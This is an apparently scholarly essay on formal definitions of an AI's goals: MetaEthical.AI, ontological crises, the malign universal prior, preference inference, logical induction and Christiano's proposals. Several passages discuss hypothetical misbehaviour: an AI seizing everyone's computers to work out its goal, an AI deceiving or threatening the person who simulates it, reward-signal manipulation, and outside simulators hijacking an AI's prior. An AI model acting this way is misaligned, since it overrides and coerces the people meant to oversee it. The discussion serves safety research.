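The premise that the inputs exist requires more than the existence of the world and people's brains, because the program's input is a causal model of a brain. Such a model depends on which variables it includes and how finely it divides time, much as the measured length of Britain's coast depends on the ruler. The coast is about 2,800 km long when measured with a 100 km ruler and about 3,400 km with a 50 km ruler. The choice of model would not matter if every accurate model led to the same values, but nobody has shown that. Ku imagines an oracle supplying the model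 and thinks whole brain emulations would probably also work. Either way, someone would have to choose among several accurate models.

### Ties and missing maximums

In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku defines a brain's decision algorithm as "the one that best satisfies" a list of criteria. This phrase picks out an algorithm only if there is a best candidate and no other is equally good.

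Suppose two readings of a brain score equally well on every criterion, but the brain prefers warmth under one and cold under the other. A program that keeps the first candidate with the top score will return whichever reading it tries first, so it returns a value even though the definition does not determine which one.

Ties do not affect Kolmogorov complexity. If two different 120-bit programs are both the shortest that print x, C(x) is still 120. MetaEthical.AI, however, must identify the winning reading, not just its score. Ku could keep all the tied readings and combine their preferences, as the program already does with a brain's possible futures. In this example, though, combining a reading that prefers warmth with one that prefers cold would just produce another tie.

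There may also be no best candidate. For example, there could be an endless series of readings, each attributing slightly more detailed beliefs to the brain than the one before, in which reading n has a charity score of n/(n + 1), giving 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Each reading scores lower than the next, so there is no most charitable reading, and a program looking for one would run forever.

A penalty for complexity guarantees that there is a best reading, and the size of the penalty determines which reading that is. If we subtract 0.01n from the nth reading's score, the ninth reading scores highest, with 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81. If we subtract 0.0001n, the ninety-ninth scores highest.

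Ku's compression requirement may act as such a penalty. The problem also disappears if there are finitely many candidates, because a finite list of scores has a maximum. The program's searches may all be finite, but this needs a proof. A version that ranks gambles might have infinitely many candidates.

An exact formula can leave such questions open even for its author. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* defines how good each decision available to an agent is. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before observing anything.) The definition gives every mathematical statement a probability of 1/2, then adjusts these probabilities by ruling out contradictions up to a certain length. A decision's value is the expected utility, assuming the agent makes that decision.

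This works until the analysis is deep enough to prove that the agent will not make the decision. The assumption that it does then has probability zero, and calculating the value would mean dividing by zero. The definition therefore uses the deepest analysis at which the probability is still positive. If there is no deepest one, it uses the limit of the results as the analysis deepens. In the discussion, the author could neither prove nor disprove that the probabilities of undecidable statements converge, but said that this does not matter if the utility function is computable. For other utility functions, some decisions might have no defined value, even though every symbol in the formula has a meaning.

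### Whether the answer is the one we wanted

If the code returns a value and no ties affect the result, the definition is well formed, consistent and unique. Whether it is faithful depends on the remaining premise, that the value is what we were asking about.

A useless definition can meet all the other conditions. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the action the agent would take after a given history and 0 to every other action. For the four-cell brain, anyone can read this function off the table. It exists, it is the only function the rule picks out, and it is small enough to store on a pocket calculator. But the brain scores 1 at every step, whether or not it is aching, so an AI serving this function would have nothing to improve.

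Ku's criteria are meant to exclude answers like this. But Ku's further check, against our concept of "ought", may not be independent. If people use Ku's theory of meaning to work out what "ought" means, a mistake in that theory could affect both sides of the comparison, and the two could match even though both are wrong.

In *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, Hambly and Yeo argue that when ethical conclusions are derived in a certain way from a theory of what moral words refer to, the justification for the premises does not carry over to the conclusion. For example, suppose we accept the theory that "wrong" refers to whatever people would condemn after reflection, partly because it implies that torture is wrong. We can't then cite the theory as independent evidence that torture is wrong.

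Hambly and Yeo's argument concerns the justification of moral beliefs, so it does not show that Ku's definition is mistaken. But we would have reason to believe a surprising result from MetaEthical.AI about what we should value only if we had good reason to trust the theory in the code. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* describes metaethics as unsolved, with flawed or inconclusive arguments for every proposed solution. If so, nobody can yet justifiably assert that the program's output is what we were asking about, however well the code runs.

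### Definition or construction

In an older forum dispute, one commenter expected to give an AI its goal by pointing to a human as an agent with a utility function and telling the AI to maximise that function. The commenter thought there should be a mathematical operation that turns a record of any agent, such as an uploaded brain or a set of chat logs, into a utility function. The operation would not be specific to humans, so it would also work for animals and aliens.

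A critic asked how you would get a utility function from a file listing every neuron and connection in someone's brain and a simulator that accurately predicts what the brain will do. The critic wanted a construction, or at least some evidence that one was possible. Without either, the plan relied on a component that nobody knew how to build and that might be as hard to build as the whole AI.

The defender saw no need for a construction because an AI could take the mathematical definition as input and estimate its value. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* takes a similar approach, which its author calls non-constructive because it assigns values to decisions without giving an algorithm for making them.

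Another objection was that people have no utility functions to find. They may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or pay to learn early whether they got a job even though the news won't affect anything they do. The defender compared people to a chess program that sometimes follows a hasty rule, such as giving check whenever it can, and sometimes searches ten moves ahead. The program's goal is still to win, even though not all of its moves are good.

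The critic answered that it is trivial to invent a utility function for anyone by adding enough detail, such as a strong preference for stepping off with the left foot in very particular circumstances. The defender proposed choosing the utility function by which the agent is most likely to outperform a random agent, but thought the rule might also have to favour simple utility functions. Otherwise the rule would require finding a maximum in an infinite set, with no clear reason why one should exist. The defender did not yet have a final formula.

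That last admission hurts the defender's case more than the lack of a construction does. Kolmogorov complexity is well defined even though no program computes it, so the critic was asking for more than coherence requires. But an AI can't estimate the value of a formula that is unfinished or has no value. The defender needed a complete definition and a proof that exactly one utility function satisfies it. Constructing the function would be only one way to prove that it exists.

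Someone else in the discussion objected that many operations turn a brain into a utility function, and that we would need human values to tell which one is right. This objection concerns faithfulness, so even a construction would not resolve it.

Ku's program answers the critic's question almost exactly as posed. It sets out the steps from something like the neuron file and the simulator to a utility function. It is designed for an ideal computer, which would also need a halting oracle for the Kolmogorov complexity step.

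### What writing the code achieved

To write "the most charitable interpretation of a person's brain" as code, a programmer has to decide how to measure charity, how much of it to give up for a shorter description, and what to return when two interpretations tie. In an essay, the phrase can sound clear without these decisions. Ku gave up some approaches that had at first sounded appealing. Writing a definition as code exposes hidden gaps, and readers can find others, as they did with gambles, because the author has to commit to something definite.

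If Ku's code has no hidden gaps, it also shows that a precise target for an AI can be based on what people would value by their own standards. The code replaces words such as "belief", "rational" and "distortion" with formal conditions, whether or not those conditions are the right ones. Some people suspect that no definition could do this because such words will always need a human to interpret them, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every possible definition.

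Ku's program would return an answer about what a person would value after reflection even if that depended on the order in which they heard the arguments. For example, someone who hears the arguments for vegetarianism first may become a vegetarian, while the same person might not if they heard the opposing arguments first. A common objection is that there is then no fact about what the person would value. But the program weighs all of the person's possible futures, so if vegetarian futures had 51% of the weight and the others had 49%, it could output vegetarianism as the person's rational preference. This refutes the claim that no definition could give an answer, but not the objection that a lead of two percentage points is a fact about the weights and not about what the person values.

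Ku thinks of the work as a scaffold, in which someone who rejects one component could replace it with a different philosophical theory. People can at least work out by hand how this would affect a very simple brain, such as the four-cell one.

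## The parts left unspecified

Ku invites people to swap components of MetaEthical.AI for others they prefer. Some swaps would make no difference to the result. The constant c in the procedure for estimating Kolmogorov complexity is a harmless parameter of this sort, since a larger value only makes the search try more programs. Empirical inputs, such as the wiring of a brain, and philosophical choices both affect the result, but observation could settle only the empirical inputs. In code, a philosophical choice is easy to mistake for a harmless parameter, because a programmer enters both as a number or a function.

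The four components that matter most are the world model, the rule for when a brain runs a decision algorithm, the measure of simplicity, and the requirement of charity.

### The world model

MetaEthical.AI ranks outcomes that it gets from a model of the world. Ku suggests that an oracle might supply the model or that the AI might infer it. An AI that infers its model will sometimes replace it with a better one, and de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what happens to the AI's goals when it does. Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new model may not contain atoms, which would leave its utility function with nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where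 an ontology is the set of things a model includes.

AIXI avoids such crises because its rewards are part of its percepts, which keep the same form however its beliefs change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the agent may manipulate the reward signal. The alternative is to translate the agent's old utility function into its new model.

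De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make the two models as interchangeable as possible. Ideally, one could predict a step in the five-cell corridor by translating the agent's position into the four-cell model, taking the step there and translating back. The program adds up the errors in such predictions, and in predictions of what the agent will see, and adjusts the translations to reduce the total. Different random starting points led to different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

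| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |

New cell 5 has the full value of old cell 4, so the agent still goes to the right end. If its goal had been to stand in old cell 2, new cell 2 would be worth 1 and new cell 3 about 0.5, although nobody had specified that success could be partial.

The translation depends only on the structure of the two models, not on the reason for the goal. The programmers may have wanted a guard under a window three steps from the left wall. In the longer corridor that is cell 4, which the translation values at 0. De Blanc finds this answer less plausible than the right end. But the original utility function gives no basis for choosing between them, because cell 4 was the right end of the four-cell corridor. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely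 many states, and it would take too long for large ones.

Ku's theory of meaning avoids part of the problem. A brain that wants to change "whatever causes this chill and that frost" can keep this preference through a revolution in physics, as long as something still causes both. Difficulties return when the new model contains several candidates for that cause. For example, a more detailed model may represent air temperature and wall temperature separately, and both contribute to the chill. The program then has to determine how much the brain cares about each.

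Sometimes it is unclear whether the new model contains the thing we value. Many people think conscious suffering is bad, but a low-level causal model has no variable called "consciousness". Eliminativists conclude that consciousness does not exist. Reductionists conclude that it is a physical process that differs from what we had imagined. Ku is a reductionist, partly because this view makes better sense of our values. An eliminativist who cares only about conscious pleasure and pain seems forced to conclude that nothing matters.

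An eliminativist and a reductionist could agree about the position of every particle and still build AIs with opposite attitudes to suffering. So although the physics in the world model is an empirical input, translating people's values into that physics involves philosophical choices.

### When a brain runs a decision algorithm

Ku adopts David Chalmers's requirement that an algorithm match a brain's causal structure for all possible inputs, including those the brain never receives. Suppose we record the four-cell brain for a day and pair each of its states with one tick of a clock. If matching the recorded day were enough, the clock would also run the brain's decision algorithm and want warmth. Chalmers's requirement rules this out, because a cold room would change what the brain does next but not what the clock does next.

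Chalmers's requirement alone would allow a description of the brain as a set of switches, with no beliefs or desires. Ku needs Daniel Dennett's argument to include them.

The reader who raised the thermostat objection thought that judging goals by what is inside a system leaves out the outside world. Two identical thermostats each have a metal spring that closes a switch below 20°C, but one switch runs a heater and the other runs a cooler. The heated room stays at about 20°C. Once the other room falls below 20°C, the cooler keeps running and makes the room as cold as it can. Judged by their usual effects, the thermostats have different goals, and an AI serving both would have to find a compromise. But they have the same goal if we judge by what is inside them, and the AI should then connect the second thermostat to a heater.

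Ku answers that meaning depends on what happens inside the system and the world only determines what the meaning picks out, which favours connecting the heater. Ku also thinks the simplest systems represent only their own sensory states, so holding a match to each spring would work just as well.

In the reader's other example, a superintelligence whose first human had an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first met humans in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that they value nutritious food and healthy babies. The brains are much the same in both cases, and only their surroundings differ. Ku's program handles this case well because it considers how a brain would respond to every possible input, which doesn't depend on the inputs the brain actually gets.

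But most possible inputs are noise, patterns of nerve signals that no eye or ear would ever produce. If all inputs count equally, the best description of a brain will mostly describe how it reacts to noise. Giving likely inputs more weight makes the person's surroundings matter again, as the reader said they should.

Ku holds that physical states count as beliefs and desires when they play the right role. This answers someone who doubts that beliefs exist, but not the reader's later question of whom such an explanation is better for, because somebody still has to decide what the right role is. That can't be determined from a brain scan, so the criterion is a philosophical choice, which Ku makes openly and gives reasons for. In Ku's program, an explanation is better partly because it is shorter.

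### The shortest description of a person

Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, points out that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may consist mainly of that description rather than a description of the person.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that writing out a brain's wiring takes 10^15 bits. Specifying the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe takes 10,000 bits, and picking out one brain in the resulting universe takes another 1,000. The shortest program then simulates the whole universe and reads off what the brain does. At 11,000 bits, it is far shorter than any realistic account of the person's beliefs and desires, so such an account would not compress the behaviour further. Ku's compression requirement would do little to separate good interpretations from bad ones,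 and the choice would depend mostly on the other criteria.

Counting running time as well as length may not solve the problem. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, a simulation of 10^120 steps adds only about 400 bits and is still easily favored. A much harsher penalty would exclude it, but might also exclude the true explanation of many other things, since our universe may itself take an enormous amount of computation. Christiano concluded that changing the measure might remove particular hazards, but that the hazards did not look readily solvable in general.

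Another of these hazards is that someone with far greater resources could be simulating the person, and could alter the results of whatever procedure we use to specify them. In 2016 Christiano developed a related idea into an argument that agents inside the universal prior's hypotheses could influence its predictions. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restates it roughly as follows:

1. The universal prior weighs programs by length and ignores how long they run.
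2. A very short program can simulate a universe in which intelligent life evolves. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough.
3. The inhabitants may discover that their physics is simple, and infer that their universe is among the hypotheses of anyone who uses the universal prior.
4. If they want to influence other universes, they can work out where someone is using the prior to make an important decision, and arrange for some simple feature of their own universe to spell out that person's observations.
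5. Their universe then counts as a short hypothesis that fits all the evidence. At the crucial moment, they make it give whatever prediction serves their purposes.

Xu argues that a hypothesis that predicts correctly and then lies need not be longer than one that just predicts correctly, because the program contains no instruction to lie. The inhabitants come up with the plan themselves, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length.

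Choosing a language in which such programs are long may not help either. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python that deletes every letter and digit outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to type each letter of the command "exec" ten times and have it run ordinary Python in quotation marks, which loses any safety features of the new language.

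One critic objected that the inhabitants cannot know which part of their universe the program reads out. The discussion of *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* gives the example of a small machine with 80 instructions, each of which may write a 0, a 1 or nothing. That makes 3^80 (about 10^38) possible ways to produce output, and nothing inside the simulated universe is evidence of which one is real. Christiano answered that the inhabitants need only do better than the competing explanation. If the observations come from a camera, an honest hypothesis also has to pick out that camera from everything else in its universe, which takes many bits. The inhabitants can send their message through many conspicuous channels at once, such as the most energetic events in their universe. The effort might also be small. If a civilisation decides at random whether to make the attempt,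 with a 1% probability of going ahead, its hypothesis needs only about 7 more bits.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, by nostalgebraist, raises a different problem. The inhabitants can influence the universal prior, but they live in a computable universe, so they cannot calculate the prior or simulate anyone who uses it, and therefore cannot predict how it will be used. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they could not influence the approximation, because it would favour fast programs and a program that simulates a whole universe is very slow. A commenter replied that an expert who advises a government can guess what will impress the officials without building a copy of the government. Whether such guesses would be accurate enough is still in dispute.

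*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a former sceptic who now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw. Nothing in the universal prior implies that its user is a computer or a brain, so under that prior it is a strange coincidence that the observations come from a decision-maker and not from a dust cloud. A universe whose inhabitants seek out decision-makers explains the coincidence. But the argument also needs this universe to be simple, to evolve life fairly early, to have plenty of computing power, and to contain agents who care about other universes. The author guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

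This dispute matters for any definition that uses the universal prior to find a person or that person's answer. If the manipulators' hypothesis got most of the weight, the AI might serve a simulated "user" they had designed. Kosoy's proposals and QACI include defences against this. MetaEthical.AI is safe from it if an oracle supplies the world model, but not if the AI infers the model with a universal prior. Ku allows for either.

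### Two languages, opposite values

Even without manipulators, the choice of language can reverse what a program concludes about a person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the agent's biases. Even if an observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, any reward function fits this behaviour, given a suitable planner. If an AI has no other information, whatever it does, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

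Preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward function does not solve the problem. For every pair, there is another with the opposite reward function and a planner that reverses the effect of the reward. This second pair predicts exactly the same behaviour and is only slightly longer, because "reverse" is a short instruction. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the result depends on the language used to describe the pairs.

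Suppose a woman locks her cigarettes every morning in a box with a timer that will not open until the next day. On evenings when the box is broken and the cigarettes are within reach, she smokes. Her behavior could mean that she wants to abstain but gives in to temptation, or that she wants to smoke but worries too much when she plans ahead.

Suppose every word in two languages is 4 bits long. Both languages have words for "abstain", for "smoke" and for "reverse", which swaps good choices and bad ones. The first language also has the word "temptation", for a planner that chooses well in advance and badly on the spot. The second has "worry" instead, for a planner that chooses badly in advance and well on the spot. Each language can express the other's special word by adding "reverse" to its own.

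| | She wants to abstain | She wants to smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Language with "temptation" | abstain + temptation = 8 bits | smoke + reverse + temptation = 12 bits |
| Language with "worry" | abstain + reverse + worry = 12 bits | smoke + worry = 8 bits |

A program that picks the shortest description will infer that she wants to abstain if it uses the first language, and that she wants to smoke if it uses the second. An AI acting on these inferences would repair the box in one case and throw it away in the other. If the program instead weights each description by 2^(−length), the shorter one gets 16 times the weight of the other, or about 94% of the total.

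Neither language is obviously unreasonable. Both could meet the standard that Leake and Persson set for encodings in QACI, for example. They require an encoding to be "reasonable", meaning that a computer can encode and decode quickly and without ambiguity, and that the length of the code is roughly in proportion to the information in it.

When we use two languages for prediction, the differences between them eventually stop mattering, because the evidence rules out the wrong hypotheses. Here, both interpretations predict everything the woman will ever do, so watching her can't rule out either one. After a thousand more days, the gap would still be 4 bits.

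Defenders of simplicity sometimes reply that the same goals will be natural in every language a physical machine could practically use. This is plausible when one description is much shorter than the other. Defining a win at chess takes far fewer bits than listing every move a player would make, and no ordinary language will reverse that. The reply is less plausible for the two interpretations of the smoker, which differ by a single instruction, as does every pair of opposites that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

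In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku suggests a finite approximation to Kolmogorov complexity. Using it would still require choosing a language, and would also require choosing an approximation. Of the four components, simplicity best fits the description of a concealed philosophical choice. In the example, it determines whether the woman's evenings or her mornings are taken to show what she wants, even though it looks like a harmless parameter and nearly is one for pure prediction.

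### Charity, and the line between a bias and a value

Ku relies on charity as well as simplicity. Charity excludes any interpretation on which someone always acts against their own preferences, but it cannot decide between the two interpretations of the smoker, because under each she chooses well in one situation and badly in the other. Counting occasions instead of situations would break the tie, but her deepest wishes would then depend on how well the box works. If it works on six days out of seven, she locks it seven times a week and smokes once, so she chooses well seven times out of eight under the interpretation that she wants to abstain. If it is usually broken and she stops bothering with it, the count favours the interpretation that she wants to smoke.

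Too much charity causes a different problem. A third interpretation of the smoker is that she wants to lock up her cigarettes in the morning and wants to smoke in the evening if she can, so she never makes a mistake. Suppose this goal takes four words to state ("in advance, lock, on the spot, smoke"), or 16 bits, and the program adds a penalty of m bits for each situation in which an interpretation has her choosing badly. The best of the other interpretations then scores 8 + m. If m is below 8, the program selects that interpretation, which gives her a goal and a weakness. If m is above 8, it selects the third, in which she already does exactly what she wants, and an AI that serves her will change nothing. Somebody has to choose m without any help from observing her.

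Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour, but Ku's program can also search the brain for higher-order standards. If the woman has a standard against acting on cravings, the program can treat her evenings as lapses. But she may well also have a standard against letting anxiety run her life, as other people do. The program must also first classify a state of her brain as a standard rather than another worry, which again depends on charity and simplicity.

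The reader who asked how to tell a distortion from a rational value also asked whether a higher-order standard could itself be a distortion. Ku said no, even if the person ends up rejecting it. A rejected standard is more like a reason that other reasons outweigh. We can ask whether a standard is rational, but only by appealing to the person's other standards, or to the standard itself if it applies to itself. Ku added that the definition of distortion is meant only to correct for the influence of the particular circumstances in which the program simulates the brain, not to cover everything irrational.

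This gives a clear rule for the smoker once her standards are known. She should abstain if her standard against cravings outweighs her standard against anxiety, and smoke if the reverse is true. If neither outweighs the other, Ku's definition provides no further way to decide, because Ku does not believe in norms that apply to all agents.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions such as charity "normative", meaning that nobody can deduce them from observations of the agent, but they do not consider these assumptions arbitrary. People constantly judge one another to be irrational, and their judgements often agree, which suggests that they share many assumptions. A programmer could survey such judgements and choose the value of m that fits them best. Defining charity would then be largely empirical, although deferring to common opinion would still be a philosophical choice. The survey would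 work well for someone who misreads a timetable and misses a train, but it would help less with the smoker, about whom a doctor and a libertarian may disagree even when they know the same facts.

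## How an AI could pursue a goal it cannot calculate

If somebody settles all these choices and gives an AI a finished definition of what it should value, the AI could pursue that goal by acting on beliefs about what the definition equals, without knowing its value. It could not calculate the value directly, because no real computer could run Ku's program in full, or the thousands of years of simulated thought that Christiano's 2012 definition allows. Similarly, a company can try to maximise its profits over the next ten years without knowing what anything will cost by then.

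Unlike the company, which is unsure about future events, the AI would be unsure about mathematics. The inputs to Ku's program determine its output, which the AI hasn't worked out.

### Uncertainty about mathematical facts

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. You might be unsure because the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, in which case you have to look at the coin to find out. Or you might know that the program determines whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not have done the calculation. You can resolve that uncertainty just by thinking.

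Standard probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In ordinary logic, any statement implies every true statement. So if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Logical induction relaxes this requirement by treating beliefs as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 70% must be willing to buy or sell its share for 70 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, which roughly means they are reasonably fast.

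Suppose a program prints a single digit, and the reasoner prices "it prints 0" at 70 cents and "it prints 1" at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.30 and pay out at most $1, because the program can't print both. If the reasoner keeps making this mistake about new programs, the trader's profits grow forever. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price such pairs at about $1 or less in total, even when it hasn't had time to run the programs. Similarly, if nobody can predict distant digits of π efficiently, it learns to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7.

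Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that does this. Each day it considers more traders and sets prices at which they can gain almost nothing as a group. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add that logical inductors strongly trust their own reasoning. Without this trust, an AI with a goal it cannot calculate would have no reason to think longer before acting.

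The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use, and it doesn't choose which questions to work on. Its guarantees also concern long-run performance over endless series of similar questions, whereas an AI with a formal goal mainly needs to answer the single question of what its own goal favours. A trader can make only a limited profit from one mispriced share, so a logical inductor can be badly wrong about a single statement for a very long time.

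If a definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, the AI may never become certain. Even if no program shorter than 120 bits prints a particular text, there may be no proof of this. A logical inductor's probability will then settle somewhere between 0 and 1, so the AI might remain 90% sure forever.

### Acting before the answer is known

Suppose an AI gives a probability of 0.6 to its goal favouring A, leaving a valley wild, and 0.4 to its favouring B, building a city there. Choosing the option the goal favours scores 1, and choosing the other scores 0. A compromise, such as a small town in one corner of the valley, scores 0.8 whichever option the goal favours.

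| Action | If the goal favours A | If the goal favours B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act for A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Act for B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Compromise | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The AI compromises, and would do so unless it became more than 80% sure of A or of B. If the compromise scored only 0.5, the AI would choose the action that is best under A. Its caution therefore depends on having an action that does fairly well under both possibilities.

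If the AI knew the answer, it would always get 1, so it would sacrifice up to 0.2 for perfect knowledge. Partial knowledge may be worth nothing. Suppose a short calculation would leave the AI either 75% or 45% sure of A, with equal probability. It would compromise in both cases, so it has no reason to do the calculation. A longer calculation that would leave it 90% sure of one answer or the other would raise its expected payoff from 0.8 to 0.9, so that calculation is worth 0.1.

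In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano uses the same idea to avoid choosing a theory of rational decision in advance. The definition scores each available action, rather than each possible world, by how good Christiano would judge it after ideal reflection. The AI then takes the action with the highest expected score. Philosophers disagree about how to evaluate actions, but this definition leaves that question for the reflection to settle, and the AI treats the answer as one more thing it is unsure about.

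The people reflecting must understand what each action would lead to, but Christiano argues that they need only be as wise as the AI, because good consequences that the AI can't foresee can't influence its choice. Christiano is less sure that an advanced AI would work by scoring actions one at a time, since it would also have to decide what to think about and might be easier to organise around a goal for the world.

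### Utility without a computable function

Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that a computable agent can have an uncomputable utility function, as long as it doesn't have to calculate a world's utility from a complete description of that world.

Demski's example is a button that an agent can push on any day. Pushing it at some point is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. A program given the full history of a world could search for a push and return 10 when it found one. But if there was no push, the program would search forever. No program can rule out a push, because it can read only finitely many days before answering, and a push might come on any later day. This simple utility function is therefore uncomputable.

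The agent can still have an expected utility and update it. If, for example, it starts with a 1/4 probability that it will never push the button, and a probability of 3/8 that it will push it on the first day, 3/16 on the second, 3/32 on the third and so on, its expected utility is 10 × 3/4 − 10 × 1/4 = 5. This falls to 2 after one day without a push, about −1.4 after two days, and about −4.5 after three. The agent can calculate all of this without knowing whether it will ever push the button, and with these beliefs it would push it immediately.

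A reviewer of the essay doubted that the calculation would usually be this easy. Suppose someone picks a program at random, and the agent pushes the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. It is easy to check whether the agent pushes the button on a given day. But the probability that it ever does is the probability that a random program stops. This probability is called Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it to arbitrary accuracy. The reviewer also wasn't convinced that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions.

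The reviewer's example shows that expected utilities can be uncomputable too. An agent can still have a provisional estimate, because Chaitin's constant is lower semicomputable. Demski prefers logical induction for such estimates, but acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about questions like whether a program ever stops. If delaying the button push had some benefit, an agent based on logical induction might delay forever while still believing that it would eventually push the button. Its beliefs would be consistent, but its designers could reasonably object to its behavior.

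### Objections to Christiano's 2012 definition

Readers of Christiano's 2012 definition saw early on that the AI would only have to reason about the number the simulated person would output, not run the simulation. They disagreed about whether it could do this well or safely.

The AI might be unable to connect the definition to anything it observes, because the definition contains brain-scan data and mathematics but no reference to a person the AI can meet. Suppose the volunteer tells the AI that cruelty is wrong. The AI can use this as evidence about what the simulated person would conclude only if it realises that the simulation fits a scan of this volunteer and so probably reasons as they do. Christiano hoped that an AI as smart as us could work this out, since we can, and that it might then learn about the definition by watching people or asking them questions.

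Christiano had doubts about the step in which the AI draws mathematical conclusions from what it observes. This seemed to require something like a universal prior, which might convince the AI that someone with strange motives was simulating it. A reader suggested that the AI could ask the simulated person which prior to use. But another pointed out that the AI needs starting principles good enough for it to make use of the person's corrections.

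The AI might also use enormous resources on the calculation. One critic compared the proposal to fighting global warming by building a city on the Moon to work on the problem. A supporter replied that nobody has to build the city, because an AI on weak hardware can reason about what the people there would conclude. Another reader agreed in principle but said that in practice the AI might turn the universe into computers to find out.

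Suppose, in the valley example, that the AI could learn what its goal favours by seizing everyone's computers, and that it assigns a probability q to its goal counting the seizure as a loss of 0.3. Seizing the computers then has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.3q, compared with 0.8 for compromising, so the AI leaves the computers alone only if q is above 2/3. It therefore needs to be fairly sure that people's considered values oppose the seizure before it has the computing power to work out those values in detail. An AI that understands people should not find this difficult, but it must also have connected the definition of its goal to those people.

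Finally, the AI might influence the simulated person. The person controls the AI by simulating it and rewarding what the copy does, but an AI that knows its copy will behave the same way could exploit this. For example, it could adopt a policy of deceiving or threatening anyone who simulates it until they output the highest number. One reader considered this a strong argument against the whole approach.

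Another reader replied that the person should avoid simulating the AI at first, just as they should avoid running any other dangerous program. But the number must depend on the AI's behaviour to work as a reward for it, so the person eventually has to consider what the AI would do. Supporters expected the person to wait until they knew how to do this safely. The person would then have to solve much of the problem of controlling AI, although with unlimited time and computing power.

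A forum member later announced another argument against the approach but didn't describe it because it involved a topic the forum had banned. According to the post, Christiano agreed that the argument was serious. Several commenters discussed blackmail in the replies, and one claimed that any AI that reasons about its copies in this way is vulnerable until somebody works out how to make it immune.

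### Christiano's move to questions an AI can answer

Christiano and colleagues took a different approach in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded. The new definition replaces the single person with an unlimited computer by a chain of ordinary people in possible futures:

1. The AI considers many actions and predicts the world that each would lead to.
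2. You ask it about the future versions of yourself in these worlds, and pick the one you would most trust to decide for you.
3. The AI predicts which future person that version of you would pick, then whom that person would pick, and so on for a long time.
4. It takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

Each choice should be easy. If you would be well fed tomorrow in one world and miss a meal in another, you might pick the version of yourself who ate. You don't have to know what either world would be like in a thousand years, because people later in the chain will understand more.

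When a reader asked why he made the change, Christiano gave two concerns about the 2012 version. His bigger concern was that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried that the simulated person would live so differently from real people that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. The new version requires only fairly easy predictions about people, and predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would have to make anyway.

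The AI also doesn't have to predict what people will eventually value. It can keep them safe, gain resources and influence useful for many purposes, and wait for them to decide. This is like the compromise in the valley and depends on a similar condition. Christiano and colleagues assume that an AI can protect people and leave them fairly happy while it competes for resources.

Small mistakes in each choice could add up over a long chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already face this risk, since each day's decisions affect who they will be tomorrow. They worry more about manipulation that nobody notices. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows you a ten-second advert, and five years later you decide to devote your life to making paperclips, though no single step looked wrong. Almost all the versions of you who saw one of the many other possible adverts would think that a waste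 of a life. The definition could therefore favour what you would conclude in most of the futures that look equally good to you now.

This remedy can fail when normal conditions are only a small share of the possible ones. If people slowly went mad in most kinds of air, the few versions of you who breathed ordinary air would be outvoted by mad ones. Christiano and colleagues would make an exception for conditions like those in which humans evolved. They expect formalizing all this to be complicated, and don't know whether it will work.

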